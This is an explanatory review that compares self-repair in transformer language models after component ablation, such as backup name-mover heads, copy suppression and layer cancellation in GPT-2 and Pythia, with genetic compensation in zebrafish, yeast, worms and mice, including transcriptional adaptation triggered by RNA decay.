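Backup heads copy the correct name themselves when the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues examined the weights connecting the name movers to later heads and found that backup heads respond to the name movers in the opposite way to suppressing heads:

| Type of head | When name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
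| Suppressing | Attends to "Mary" more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup | Attends to "Mary" less | Raises its logit |

Removing the name movers therefore shifts both kinds of heads in favor of the correct answer, "Mary". Suppressing heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less, while backup heads attend to it more and raise its logit more.

The backup may already contribute a little before anything is ablated. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation*, for example, head 10.6 in GPT-2 small gives 29% of its attention to the correct name in the intact model. It directly adds only 0.07 logits to the gap between the names, but this rises to 0.21 after the name movers are removed.

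It is less clear what triggers the change. McDougall and colleagues removed only one part of what the later heads received from the name movers, the part that raises the logit of "Mary". Most backup heads hardly changed, so they must respond mainly to something else.

Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that backup heads may respond to changes that reach them through other components, rather than directly to the loss of the name movers' output. Working with Pythia models, they removed that output from the input to selected backup heads but left it available to every other component. Those heads' contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly, whereas they rose when the name movers were fully ablated.

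This is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of the weights in GPT-2 small, in which the name movers directly suppress the backups. However, the two studies used different models, and the backups may work differently in each. Weights also show which effects a connection favours, but not how much the connection matters in a given run.

Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, which amounts to zero-ablating every component between the two groups. The backup heads then began copying names. This suggests that the cue for copying a name is already in the stream before the name movers act, and that some component between the two groups normally stops the backup heads from responding to it.

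### How much each mechanism contributes

Gupta and colleagues divided the repair in their Pythia models into released suppression, changes in the other heads and MLP layers, and normalization. The figures below are in logits and come from the ablations described earlier, which removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution from each model:

| Pythia model | Released suppression | Other heads and MLP layers | Normalization | Total repair |
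|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 1B | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 1.4B | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| 2.8B | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| 6.9B | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 12B | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

The three smallest models more than made up for their losses, but in different ways. Released suppression accounted for most of the repair in the 410M model and almost none in the 1B and 1.4B models. We therefore cannot assume that a mechanism found in one model explains repair in another, even when both were trained on the same data in the same order.

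The column for other heads and MLP layers combines the responses of backup heads with those of any name movers that Gupta and colleagues left in place and of MLP neurons that may just be erasing less. In the 1B model, however, one head accounted for at least 90% of the positive response among the remaining attention heads, so that model probably has a single dominant backup head.

### Why would training produce this?

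Language models can compensate for losing a component, which is strange because nobody removes their components in normal use. The DeepMind team points out that this robustness looks like a waste of parameters.

Self-repair does not require dropout, since it occurred in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without dropout. The Pythia models had no dropout either. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout as a cause because it would teach a network not to depend too heavily on any one activation, and OpenAI did train GPT-2 with a dropout rate of 10%.

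Dropout might still increase self-repair. In an informal forum report, compensation seemed weaker in GPT-Neo, which also had no dropout, than in models with dropout. Removing three of GPT-Neo's induction heads improved its predictions when a fourth was intact but made them worse when the fourth was missing. However, GPT-Neo differs from those models in other ways too.

Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, made a more controlled comparison by training otherwise similar models with and without dropout. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, one method of editing stored facts worked slightly better on models trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, which would make the fact harder to change. But a second editing method showed no significant difference, and they did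 not test self-repair. Ablating heads in matched models like these would be a much better test of whether dropout contributes to self-repair.

The DeepMind team suggested that weight updates during training might occasionally break a component, giving an advantage to networks that could cope with the loss. They called this "natural dropout" and stressed that it was conjecture. It would explain why models trained without dropout repair themselves, but the team offered no evidence that such breakages occur or that they encourage repair.

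Another explanation is iterative inference, in which each layer refines a draft answer held in the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda imagine a signal in the stream that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name does so and also writes a signal that the copying is done. If that head is removed, the second signal is missing, so a later head with the same ability copies the name. The model could then compensate for missing heads even if none had ever been removed during training.

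Some good evidence supports this. When researchers apply the model's final step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, they often get a rough version of the eventual prediction. Rushing and Nanda also report that the backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, so they are not merely spares. They also found a head in GPT-2 Medium that contributed less the more of its own output they added to its input, as we would expect if the output included a signal that the job was done.

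But other heads contributed *more* when Rushing and Nanda did this, which a signal of completion would not explain. They also note that models use complex circuits whose steps must happen in a particular order, so a later head cannot easily take over an early step. They saw no more sign of repair in previous-token heads than in induction heads, and suggest that these tasks may be so basic that the model has heads dedicated to them. The report on GPT-Neo describes compensation among induction heads, so this may not always hold.

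*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) offers mixed evidence for iterative inference. It found that the second half of a model's layers mainly refines the next-token probabilities using information already in the stream, which fits the idea well. But skipping one of these layers had little effect on the computations in later layers. If later layers routinely finished what an earlier one left undone, we would expect a larger change. A response confined to one or two heads might still be too small to detect when comparing whole layers.

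Iterative inference is therefore a plausible explanation for backup heads, but not for all self-repair. It does not explain the self-repair that comes from normalization, and erasure may exist for unrelated reasons.

### Does erasure have a purpose?

McDougall and colleagues speculate that copy suppression keeps a model from being too confident. Extra confidence in a nearly certain prediction helps little if the prediction is right and hurts a lot if it is wrong. In GPT-2 small, they found that most heads made the model more overconfident, while head 10.7 stood out for making it less overconfident. They also speculate that such heads may develop to correct early layers that copy words too readily.

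Gupta and colleagues have a related hypothesis, that suppression develops to correct an overshoot, in which the gap between the names is larger after an intermediate layer than at the output. They found an overshoot in the four smaller Pythia models but not in the two largest, where the gap was largest at the output. During training, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together.

The evidence for this is not strong. The overshoot disappeared when Gupta and colleagues compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of with the wrong name. The 1B and 1.4B models also overshot, but released almost no suppression after the ablation. Because Gupta and colleagues only observed the models during training, they could not show that the overshoot caused the suppression.

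Researchers disagree in a similar way about why neighbouring layers tend to cancel part of each other's output. Patrawala and colleagues interpret this as "propose-and-reject", in which one layer adds candidate features of the text and the next removes those that do not fit. The cancelling was absent at the start of training and then grew. It was most common on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation marks, whose meaning depends heavily on context. The next layer also cancelled some kinds of content almost entirely while reinforcing others, which suggested that the cancelling was selective.

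*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) traces most of this cancelling to how the MLP layers in many current models use gates. Each neuron measures how much of a certain direction is in the stream and multiplies the result by a gate. The usual gate functions dip slightly below zero, so a neuron with a closed gate multiplies its measurement by a small negative number instead of zero. If the neuron writes in roughly the direction it reads, it subtracts a little of that direction from the stream.

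One such neuron has little effect, but most gates are closed at any given token, and most neurons in the middle layers write roughly in the direction they read. Together, these neurons make the MLP layer cancel between 15% and 46% of an average direction in the stream, depending on the model. In all ten models with gates, the MLP layer cancelled the previous layer's output less than it cancelled output from that same layer at another token, so the cancellation is not selective rejection.

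Dam and Gopalakrishnan then tested the explanation by gradually removing the negative part of the gate function while continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs rose from −0.18 to +0.02, so the cancelling disappeared. When they trained the model for just as long without changing the gates, the similarity stayed at −0.17. Removing the negative part made the model's predictions somewhat worse, but small models trained from scratch without it showed no clear loss in performance, so the cancelling may not be useful.

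Ablating a component in a model with leaky gates should also leave the later MLP layers with less to cancel, and the formula would count some of the difference as repair. We do not know how much, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured the whole output of each layer, not its effect on the correct token's logit. Leaky gates cannot explain erasure in GPT-2 or Pythia, whose MLP layers have no gates.

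### Function or by-product?

Rushing and Nanda warn that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting results of putting a model into a state it would never normally reach. An ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input could produce, and training does not prepare a model to respond sensibly to it. Self-repair through normalization is the clearest example.

Copy suppression is probably also a by-product, but of a different kind. When the name movers are ablated, head 10.7 has no strongly predicted name to suppress, which is common in ordinary text. Its response is normal and looks like repair only because the experimenter compares it with the intact run. Ahmad and colleagues take a similar view of the neurons they studied, whose opposition was already present in the intact model. An ablation closer to the model's normal states would not necessarily remove this kind of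 repair.

The case that compensation serves a function is strongest for backup heads, since they supply something the model would otherwise lack. Copying a name when no earlier head has done so is useful in ordinary text, so training could reward it even if no component ever failed. The backup's ability to make up for an *ablated* head would then be a by-product. Of the explanations above, only dropout and "natural dropout" imply that training rewards a model for surviving damage, but self-repair does not require dropout, and "natural dropout" remains untested.

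## Genetic compensation: how a knockout can hide what a gene does

According to El-Brolosy and Stainier, researchers first reported compensation for a knocked-out gene in 1969, in yeast. Only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory. Some of the remaining genes may matter only in harsher conditions. Others may do important work that the rest of the cell can take over if one is lost.

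In zebrafish, two ways of disabling the same gene gave different results. In *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015) mutated more than 20 zebrafish genes, one at a time, and found that few of the mutations harmed the embryo. Other researchers had already published defects caused by morpholino knockdown for ten of these genes, but the mutants did not have those defects. Kok and colleagues also compared published knockdowns with a larger collection of mutants, and about 80% of the knockdown defects were missing from the mutants.

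Xie, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response*, give the 80% as the share of gene-edited zebrafish mutants with no obvious phenotype. This differs from the original claim because their figure would also count genes that show no obvious phenotype after either knockout or knockdown.

We would expect a knockout to do at least as much damage as a knockdown, which usually leaves some of the gene's product behind. When the knockdown does more damage, its reagents may have had side effects. Another possible explanation is that the egg contains working RNA from the mother, which can sustain a mutant embryo for its first days, whereas a morpholino can block the mother's RNA too. Kok and colleagues thought maternal RNA was unlikely to explain their healthy mutants. The knockdown may also reflect the gene's function accurately, with the mutant having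 compensated for the gene's loss.

### Three ways to cover for a lost gene

The simplest way a knockout can hide what a gene does is through redundancy, in which another gene was already doing the same work. *Generating robustness*, by Weitzman, describes a study of nearly all the single-gene deletions in yeast, which found that deleting a gene was less often harmful if the gene had a duplicate. El-Brolosy and Stainier define genetic compensation as a change in RNA or protein levels that makes up for a lost function, so redundancy alone does not count, because it requires no change in the cell.

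Redundancy also doesn't guarantee a healthy knockout. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* gives the example of *smyd1a* and *smyd1b*, two related genes whose proteins are both present in heart and skeletal muscle. Fish without *smyd1b* develop muscle disease, which extra *smyd1a* can cure. But the fish did not increase *smyd1a* activity on their own, and the usual amount was not enough to prevent the disease.

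In feedback, the backup responds to the loss of the protein. The mouse gene *Rpl22* makes a protein that is part of the ribosome, which builds the cell's proteins. *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss* (2025) explains that this protein also binds the RNA of a related gene, *Rpl22l1*, and makes that RNA less stable. Without *Rpl22*, the related RNA lasts longer and the cell makes more of the related protein, so the mice build proteins normally. Because this kind of backup depends on the amount of protein, a knockdown should trigger it too. El-Brolosy and Stainier give the example of the human gene *RBL2*, where both a knockout and a knockdown raise the activity of the related gene *RBL1*.

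Transcriptional adaptation is triggered by the breakdown of faulty RNA, not by the loss of the protein. Many mutations insert or delete a few letters of DNA, which shifts how the cell reads everything after them and often creates a premature stop codon, a signal that makes the cell stop building the protein too early. Cells detect RNA with this fault and destroy it, a process called nonsense-mediated decay. This decay then raises the activity of genes with similar sequences.

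A good way to tell the three apart is to give the mutant a supply of the working product and see what the backup gene does:

| Kind | What the backup gene does | Trigger | After the working product returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Carries on as before | None | No change |
| Feedback | Becomes more active, or its product lasts longer | Loss of the protein | Goes back to normal |
| Transcriptional adaptation | Becomes more active | Decay of the mutant RNA | Stays raised |

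### Knocking down a gene that is already mutated

Modern work on transcriptional adaptation began with *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene for a protein in the matrix around the cells that line blood vessels. Knocking it down causes severe vessel defects, but most *egfl7* mutants have minor defects or none. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, investigated whether the knockdown or the knockout was misleading.

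The researchers injected the *egfl7* morpholino into *egfl7* mutants. If the morpholino were simply toxic, it should have harmed the mutants about as much as it harmed normal embryos, but the mutants had only minor defects or none. The result also counts against the idea that the mutants were healthy because they still made some working Egfl7. In that case, the morpholino should have removed the rest and caused the usual defects.

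This suggested that the mutants had adapted. Rossi and colleagues compared them with knockdown embryos and found that the mutants had more of several other matrix proteins, the Emilins, while the knockdown embryos did not. Some of the matrix genes that were more active in the mutants could rescue knockdown embryos, as we would expect if they were compensating for the loss of *egfl7*.

Rossi and colleagues found the same pattern in *vegfaa*, a gene for a protein that stimulates blood vessel growth. The related gene *vegfab* became more active in mutants but not in knockdown embryos. The researchers then made normal fish produce a defective Vegfaa protein that blocks the working version. These fish looked like *vegfaa* mutants, but their *vegfab* activity did not rise, so something about the mutation other than the loss of Vegfaa's function had to trigger the rise in mutants.

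In *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage*, Sztal, McKaige and colleagues (2018) applied the same test to a zebrafish gene for actin, a protein that muscles need to contract. Knocking the gene down with a morpholino had reproduced a human muscle disease. But mutants had only mild defects, the morpholino did not affect them, and a related actin gene was more active in them.

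### RNA decay as the trigger

In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) looked for the trigger of compensation in mutants of six zebrafish genes and in mouse cells lacking one of four other genes. In all ten cases, at least one related gene had become more active.

They first tested whether the missing protein caused the response by giving working RNA to four of the zebrafish mutants and two of the mouse cell lines. The related genes stayed as active as before, which is hard to explain by feedback. For three of the zebrafish genes, fish with one mutated and one working copy also responded, though more weakly.

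Several mutants had damaged DNA but no response, so DNA damage alone could not explain the response. The most informative were a second mutant of *hbegfa* and one of *vcla*. Both had a premature stop codon, like the mutants that responded, but their cells had destroyed little or none of the faulty RNA. In every mutant El-Brolosy and colleagues examined, the response went together with a fall in the mutant gene's RNA. The cells were still making this RNA at a normal rate or faster, so the fall must have come from decay.

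A correlation could not show that RNA decay caused the response, so the researchers tried both blocking decay and triggering it. To block it, they disabled *upf1*, a gene essential to nonsense-mediated decay, in three of the zebrafish mutants. More of the faulty RNA survived, and expression of the related genes no longer rose. To trigger decay, they injected normal embryos with RNA that cells destroy quickly because it lacks the protective cap at its front end. Expression of related genes rose even though the embryos had no mutation. The injection had no effect when the uncapped RNA included a sequence that protects it from this destruction.

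Compensation also depended on the RNA's sequence. One of the six zebrafish genes, *hif1ab*, partly resembles its relative *epas1a*. Uncapped RNA made only from the parts of *hif1ab* that resemble *epas1a* raised *epas1a*'s activity, but RNA made from the other parts did not. In three of the mouse cell lines, at least half of the genes that resembled the mutated one became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes.

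However, hundreds of genes had become more active in these cells, and most did not resemble the mutated gene. Some may have been responding to the lost protein or to the other changes, so a gene that becomes more active in a mutant is not necessarily a backup for the mutated gene.

### Knockouts that make no RNA

If RNA decay triggers compensation, a knockout that makes no RNA should not cause it. El-Brolosy and colleagues built such knockouts by deleting either the whole gene or its promoter, the stretch of DNA where the cell begins copying the gene into RNA. For three zebrafish genes and three mouse genes, expression of the related gene did not increase. For *egfl7*, expression of the *emilin* genes still increased, but less than in the earlier mutants.

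Without the full response, the mutants were worse off:

| Gene | Compared with a knockout whose RNA decays, a knockout that makes no RNA has |
|---|---|
| *egfl7* (zebrafish) | Pronounced blood vessel defects instead of normal vessels |
| *hbegfa* (zebrafish) | Slow blood circulation, which the other knockout lacks |
| *alcama* (zebrafish) | An elongated heart chamber, which the other knockout lacks |
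| *vegfaa* (zebrafish) | A stronger defect in the growth of arteries in the brain |
| *Rela* (mouse cells) | More cell death after exposure to an inflammatory signal |
| *Actb* (mouse stem cells) | Less ability to extend protrusions |

Both kinds of knockout are meant to abolish the gene's function, so a researcher who made only one would have no reason to suspect that the other would look different. Someone with only the usual kind of *egfl7* mutant would naturally conclude that blood vessels hardly need the gene.

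One worry about this comparison is that deleting a promoter or a whole gene removes much more DNA than a small mutation does, and that DNA may help control other genes. The neighbouring mouse genes *Mesp1* and *Mesp2* show that this can matter. *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* traces this compensation to a change in how an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that boosts gene activity, acts on the pair, rather than to RNA decay.

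One result from El-Brolosy and colleagues avoids the problem. They could not grow mouse cells without the promoter of *Fermt2*, so they took cells in which *Fermt2* was already mutated and reduced its transcription without deleting any of the gene. The related gene *Fermt1* became less active, as expected if the mutant RNA had been raising its activity.

El-Brolosy and colleagues also suggest that the response may affect who gets ill. For several inherited diseases, mutations that change a single building block of a protein are reportedly more common among patients than mutations that create a premature stop codon. The usual explanation is that an altered protein can do active harm. The researchers propose that some people with premature stop codons never become patients because the decay of their faulty RNA activates related genes. In one study of Marfan syndrome, the person with the mildest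 disease had a premature stop codon and very little of the mutant RNA. This fits both explanations, since less mutant RNA would also mean less of a harmful protein.

### How decay reaches related genes

Nonsense-mediated decay happens in the cytoplasm, but the related genes are in the nucleus. El-Brolosy and colleagues proposed in 2019 that proteins involved in the decay move into the nucleus and find genes that match the destroyed RNA, possibly using fragments of it as guides. They would then recruit other proteins that change how the DNA is packaged and make the genes easier to copy into RNA. In mouse cells with mutated *Rela*, the response weakened most when the researchers knocked down WDR5, part of a group of proteins called COMPASS that attaches a chemical mark associated with active genes.

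They also suggested that fragments of the decayed RNA might make the related gene more active by reducing its antisense RNA. The cell copies antisense RNA from the opposite strand of a gene's DNA, and it can suppress that gene. In fish with mutations in *hbegfa* or *vcla*, antisense RNA did fall at the mutated gene's relatives.

A group at Zhejiang University published a rival account in the same year, based on other zebrafish genes. One was *capn3a*, whose knockdown gives embryos small livers although mutants look normal. The two groups agreed that the mutant RNA, its similarity to the related genes and COMPASS were involved, but they disagreed about which protein passes on the signal. El-Brolosy and colleagues had found that the response required Upf1, while the Zhejiang group found that it required Upf3a and did not require Upf1.

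The disagreement matters because Upf1 is central to nonsense-mediated decay, whereas Upf3a plays only a minor part and may even oppose it. If compensation depends on Upf3a, RNA with a premature stop codon might act as the signal before the cell destroys it, or even if the cell never does.

Xie and colleagues, from the Zhejiang group, returned to the question in 2023 with *leg1a* and *leg1b*, two zebrafish genes involved in liver growth. Mutants lacking only one of the genes had normal livers, but mutants lacking both had small ones. The researchers then combined the *leg1a* mutation with a mutation in either *upf3a* or *upf1*. Losing *upf3a* disrupted the compensation and left the fish with smaller livers, but losing *upf1* did not. The chemical mark made by COMPASS also did not seem to be required for compensation, contrary to what both groups had suggested in 2019.

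Other recent work supports RNA decay as the trigger. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (2025) describes two ways of destroying the RNA of the mouse gene *Actg1* without a premature stop codon. One used Cas13d, an enzyme that cuts a chosen RNA, and the other built a self-cutting sequence into the gene. Both raised the activity of the related gene *Actg2*, so a premature stop codon is unnecessary, at least for this pair of genes. The self-cutting RNA raised *Actg2* activity more than any earlier method had. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* (2024) reports that a response among zebrafish relatives of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease required decay and did not depend on the protein.

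Upf3a may still matter in the fish that the Zhejiang group studied. The groups worked mostly on different genes, and a faulty RNA may increase the activity of related genes through more than one mechanism.

The strongest evidence about the route inside the nucleus comes from *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, 2026). The researchers disabled genes across the genome, one at a time, to find which ones cells need for the response, and identified ILF3, a protein that binds RNA. According to MIT News, cells without ILF3 could no longer raise the activity of the backup gene after the mRNA decayed. The researchers found ILF3 concentrated on the RNA of the related genes, and they could increase a gene's activity by artificially bringing ILF3 to its RNA. This suggests that ILF3's arrival there helps cause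 the rise.

Small fragments of the destroyed RNA contain a sequence that the related genes share, and the team proposes that this sequence guides ILF3 to those genes. Mutating the sequence weakened the response. The proposal fits the earlier finding that only similar genes respond to injected RNA, and it defines the fragments' role more precisely than the 2019 model did.

What happens to the DNA at the related gene is less clear. In the 2019 experiments, the region where transcription of *Fermt1* begins was more accessible in cells with mutated *Fermt2*, but the 2025 experiments raised *Actg2* expression without making its DNA more accessible. Opening up the DNA may therefore be part of only some responses. *Real-time imaging of transcriptional feedback in nonsense-mediated mRNA decay* (2025) followed normal and mutant copies of a gene in living cells and found rapid feedback from mRNA decay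 in the cytoplasm to transcription in the nucleus.

These findings complicate the contrast between knockouts and knockdowns. Morpholinos do not usually destroy RNA directly, so it makes sense that they do not trigger transcriptional adaptation. Cas13d is also a knockdown method, but it cuts RNA, and it did trigger adaptation. A researcher needs to know what a reagent does to the RNA before assuming that a knockdown avoids this response.

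### When related genes respond but function does not return

A related gene can become more active without fully making up for the lost one. *vegfaa* mutants increase *vegfab* expression but still have visible defects. The extra *vegfab* probably helps, since mutants that make no *vegfaa* RNA don't increase *vegfab* expression and have a stronger defect in their arteries.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a more complicated case. Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues (*Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation*, 2022) compared three mutants of *clh-1*, a gene for a chloride channel in cell membranes. Two had premature stop codons and reduced *clh-1* RNA. The third, *qa900*, lacked a large piece of the gene, but the deletion did not change how the cell read the rest, and its RNA level did not differ significantly from normal.

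| Worm | *clh-1* RNA, relative to normal | Related genes | Body width (micrometres) | Average offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | Normal | 57.9 | 250 |
| *ok658* | 0.45 | *clh-4* doubled | 59.3 | 205 |
| *qa901* | 0.15 | *clh-2* and *clh-4* fell by more than half | 65.7 | 261 |
| *qa900* | 1.57 | No change | 68.3 | 106 |

Whether the worms seem to have compensated depends on the trait measured. The *ok658* worms had nearly normal bodies, and the *qa901* worms had normal numbers of offspring but wide bodies. All three mutants were about equally bad at backing away from a touch on the nose, so no change in the related genes had restored that function. An experimenter who measured only offspring would conclude that losing *clh-1* did nothing in *qa901*, and one who measured only the response to touch would see no compensation in any of the mutants.

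Some related genes became more active, but in *qa901* two became *less* active, and Fernandez-Abascal and colleagues suggest that this may have helped too. It is not obvious why having fewer related channels would make up for a missing one, and their evidence is a correlation across very few mutants. The *qa900* worms also may not reliably show what happens without compensation, because they could be making a shortened protein that is itself harmful. However, knocking down *clh-1* in normal worms produced abnormal bodies and broods without changing the activity of the related genes, which supports the view that the other two mutants had partly compensated.

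The knockdown used RNA interference, a method in which cells destroy a chosen RNA, and it did reduce *clh-1* RNA. If any destruction of RNA were enough to trigger compensation, the related genes should have responded as *Actg2* did in mouse cells. They did not, so either the way the RNA is destroyed matters or worms and mice differ.

A modest rise in a related gene's expression can also be enough to compensate for a knockout. In normal three-day-old zebrafish embryos, *leg1a* RNA is more than ten times as abundant as *leg1b* RNA. Xie and colleagues found that *leg1b* RNA was 1.8-fold higher in *leg1a* mutants. Even a threefold increase would have replaced less than a fifth of the lost *leg1a* RNA, and the mutants' total Leg1 protein remained below normal. Their livers were still a normal size, although an earlier study by the same group found that this was not the case in winter. How much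 a related gene's expression rises is therefore a poor guide to how much function it restores.

To show that the rise in *leg1b* activity protects *leg1a* mutants, researchers have to prevent it. Knocking down *leg1b* in these mutants left the fish with almost no liver, but it also removed the help *leg1b* would have given at its normal level of activity. The morpholino used for the knockdown also shrank the livers of *leg1b* mutants, which have no working Leg1b, so part of its effect must have had another cause. The *upf3a* experiment comes closer because it interferes with the rise and leaves *leg1b* itself intact. However, Upf3a also affected the activity of hundreds of other genes in *leg1a* mutants, and some of those may have influenced the liver.

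### Healthy mutants without transcriptional adaptation

Transcriptional adaptation cannot explain every healthy knockout. For example, it seems unlikely to explain most of yeast's dispensable genes. *Signatures of nonsense-mediated mRNA decay but no evidence for transcriptional adaptation* (2026) examined wild yeast with naturally occurring mutations that cut proteins short. It found signs that the yeast destroyed the faulty RNA, but no evidence that related genes responded.

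The response can also be temporary. In the study of the gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, human cells developing into neurons compensated early but not later, and adult zebrafish brains did not compensate. When a tumour loses a copy of a gene, it makes no faulty RNA from that copy, so any compensation probably has another cause.

A mutant may look normal because the mutation did not fully disable the gene. Cells sometimes leave out the mutated section when they process the RNA, and the shortened protein may still work. If it does, the cell has no lost function to compensate for.

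The surviving organisms may also have changed genetically. Xie and colleagues cite a study of about 5,000 yeast strains, each with a different gene deleted, which found that most had acquired a mutation in one other gene that seemed to help them adapt. Researchers who compare such a strain with normal yeast may attribute the effect of two genetic changes to the missing gene alone.

Selection may have played a similar role in zebrafish with mutations in *slc25a46*, a gene whose loss causes nerve disease in people. In *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues (2020) injected embryos with gene-editing reagents, which produced different mutations in different cells, and examined the embryos without breeding from them first. Many had abnormal motor nerves. Supplying RNA from the working human gene reduced the damage, so losing the gene evidently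 caused it.

Buglo and colleagues then bred fish that carried a single mutation in every cell. These fish had normal motor nerves and resisted both a morpholino against *slc25a46* and a second dose of the original reagents. They passed the same test as the *egfl7* mutants, but apparently for a different reason. The amount of *slc25a46* RNA had not clearly fallen, and Buglo and colleagues concluded that RNA decay was not responsible. The activity of many other genes had changed, including one involved in the same part of the cell as *slc25a46*.

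Most of the fish that received the reagents died before adulthood. The few that survived to breed may have carried protective variants of other genes, a possibility that Buglo and colleagues acknowledge they could not rule out. If so, the researchers studied only descendants of fish that could already cope without the gene, and no individual fish had to respond to its loss.

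## How far the comparison between networks and genomes holds

To compare a network with a genome, we have to decide which part of the network corresponds to a gene, and more than one choice is reasonable. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), an informal note, matches a network's weights to DNA in one place and its neurons to genes in another. It recommends taking such comparisons "with a big grain of salt".

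If the weights correspond to DNA, an ablation is less like a knockout than like a drug that blocks a protein for a while, because it leaves every weight unchanged. Pruning, which sets weights to zero permanently, is more like a knockout. If each component corresponds to a gene instead, "knockout" is a better name for an ablation, but the network then has nothing like the RNA that comes between a gene and its protein.

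Whichever match we choose, the two kinds of removal differ in several ways:

| | Ablated component | Knocked-out gene |
|---|---|---|
| What is lost | The component's output, for one run | The gene's function, permanently |
| What signals the loss | A changed residual stream | Missing protein, a shortage of what it helps make, or decaying RNA |
| What can respond | Later components and normalization | Potentially any other gene |
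| How long the response takes | One run | From rapid changes in gene activity to adaptation over generations |
| What changes permanently | Nothing | The gene itself, and sometimes other genes |
| Where the robustness came from | Training | Evolution |

### What carries over

In both networks and organisms, a part may matter a great deal even if removing it alone does little harm. For example, cancer cells can often lose either gene of a related pair with little effect but die if they lose both, according to *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*.

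A backup can also look idle until the main part is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that this can happen in a network by constructing an example with two components that seem to do nothing in the intact model. They have the same activations, ablating either one has no effect, and the output is equally insensitive to small changes in each. When the main component is removed, one of the two becomes important and the other still does nothing. No score based only on these measurements of the intact model can distinguish the backup from the useless component.

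DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010), in *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion*, studied *GPD1* and *GPD2*, two related genes that help yeast make glycerol, which protects it in salty surroundings. Deleting *GPD1* in salty conditions raised the amount of Gpd2 protein, but salt alone did not, and neither did deleting *GPD1* in ordinary conditions. An experimenter who deleted *GPD1* only in ordinary conditions would therefore have missed this backup response. Similarly, removing the name movers from a network is unlikely to reveal their backups on text that has no name to copy.

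### What sets off the response

DeLuna and colleagues also tested what yeast cells respond to when they lose a gene. They attached a fluorescent tag to one protein of a related pair, grew yeast with and without the gene for the other in the same well, and compared the brightness of the cells. Of the 202 proteins they could measure well, 29 changed significantly, 23 increasing and 6 decreasing. When they deleted an unrelated gene instead, they found no significant changes, so the response was specific to the missing partner.

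*Conditional Co-Ablation* found similar specificity in GPT-2 small. The known backups stood out when the three name movers were removed, but not when the heads removed were other sets of three whose loss did about as much damage.

For three yeast genes, the signal was a shortage of what the missing protein helped to make. Lys20 is an enzyme needed to make the amino acid lysine. Yeast without the partner gene made more Lys20, but stopped doing so when DeLuna and colleagues added lysine to its food. The partner gene was still missing, so its absence alone could not have caused the increase. They found the same pattern with two other amino acids. In another pair, the signal may be the loss of the protein itself, because Hxk2 helps to repress its partner gene, *HXK1*.

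Backup heads raise the same question, since it is still unclear whether they respond to the name movers directly or through other components.

A frozen network has no counterpart to RNA decay. A mutant cell contains fragments of destroyed RNA, which a healthy cell with the same protein shortage would not have. In a network, later components receive only the numbers in the residual stream. If a head produced the replacement value on its own, and everything else was the same, every later component would respond exactly as it does to the ablation.

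Researchers can tell the biological kinds of compensation apart by restoring what was lost, and the same test shows how networks differ from genomes. In transcriptional adaptation, the related gene stays more active even after researchers supply the working product. In a frozen network, restoring a head's normal output makes the run identical to the intact run. Every backup then returns to its usual output, so no component can stay changed as the related gene does.

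Networks are also more limited than genomes in which parts can respond to a loss. DeLuna and colleagues found three pairs of yeast genes in which each protein increased when the other gene was missing. Two heads in a transformer cannot compensate for each other's loss in this way, because the later head's output never reaches the earlier head at the same token in the same run.

### The closest biological match

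*Active compensation for changes in TDH3 expression mediated by direct regulators* distinguishes passive compensation, in which a related gene's normal activity is enough to cover a loss, from active compensation, in which that activity changes. Passive compensation is the same as redundancy, and it best matches a network in which another component carries on as before. Self-repair requires a change in later outputs, so it most closely matches feedback, in which losing a protein or its function changes what the backup does.

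Some genetic feedback resembles self-repair in networks in specific ways. The protein Rpl22 suppresses a related protein, which becomes more abundant when Rpl22 is lost. Similarly, removing a name mover head might activate a backup head that it had been suppressing.

An enzyme whose amount stays the same when its partner is missing may be an even better match for a backup head. More unprocessed material may reach the enzyme, so it does more work without any change in gene activity. A backup head likewise does more with the same weights because its input has changed. DeLuna and colleagues would have missed this kind of response because they measured the amount of each protein, not how much work it did.

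The main objection is that backup heads seem to switch on. *Conditional Co-Ablation* describes them as dormant until the name movers are gone, which might seem more like transcriptional adaptation, in which damage sets off a response that was absent before. But feedback can also raise the activity of a quiet gene. Feedback and transcriptional adaptation differ in their trigger, and the only trigger available in a frozen network is a changed signal, as in feedback.

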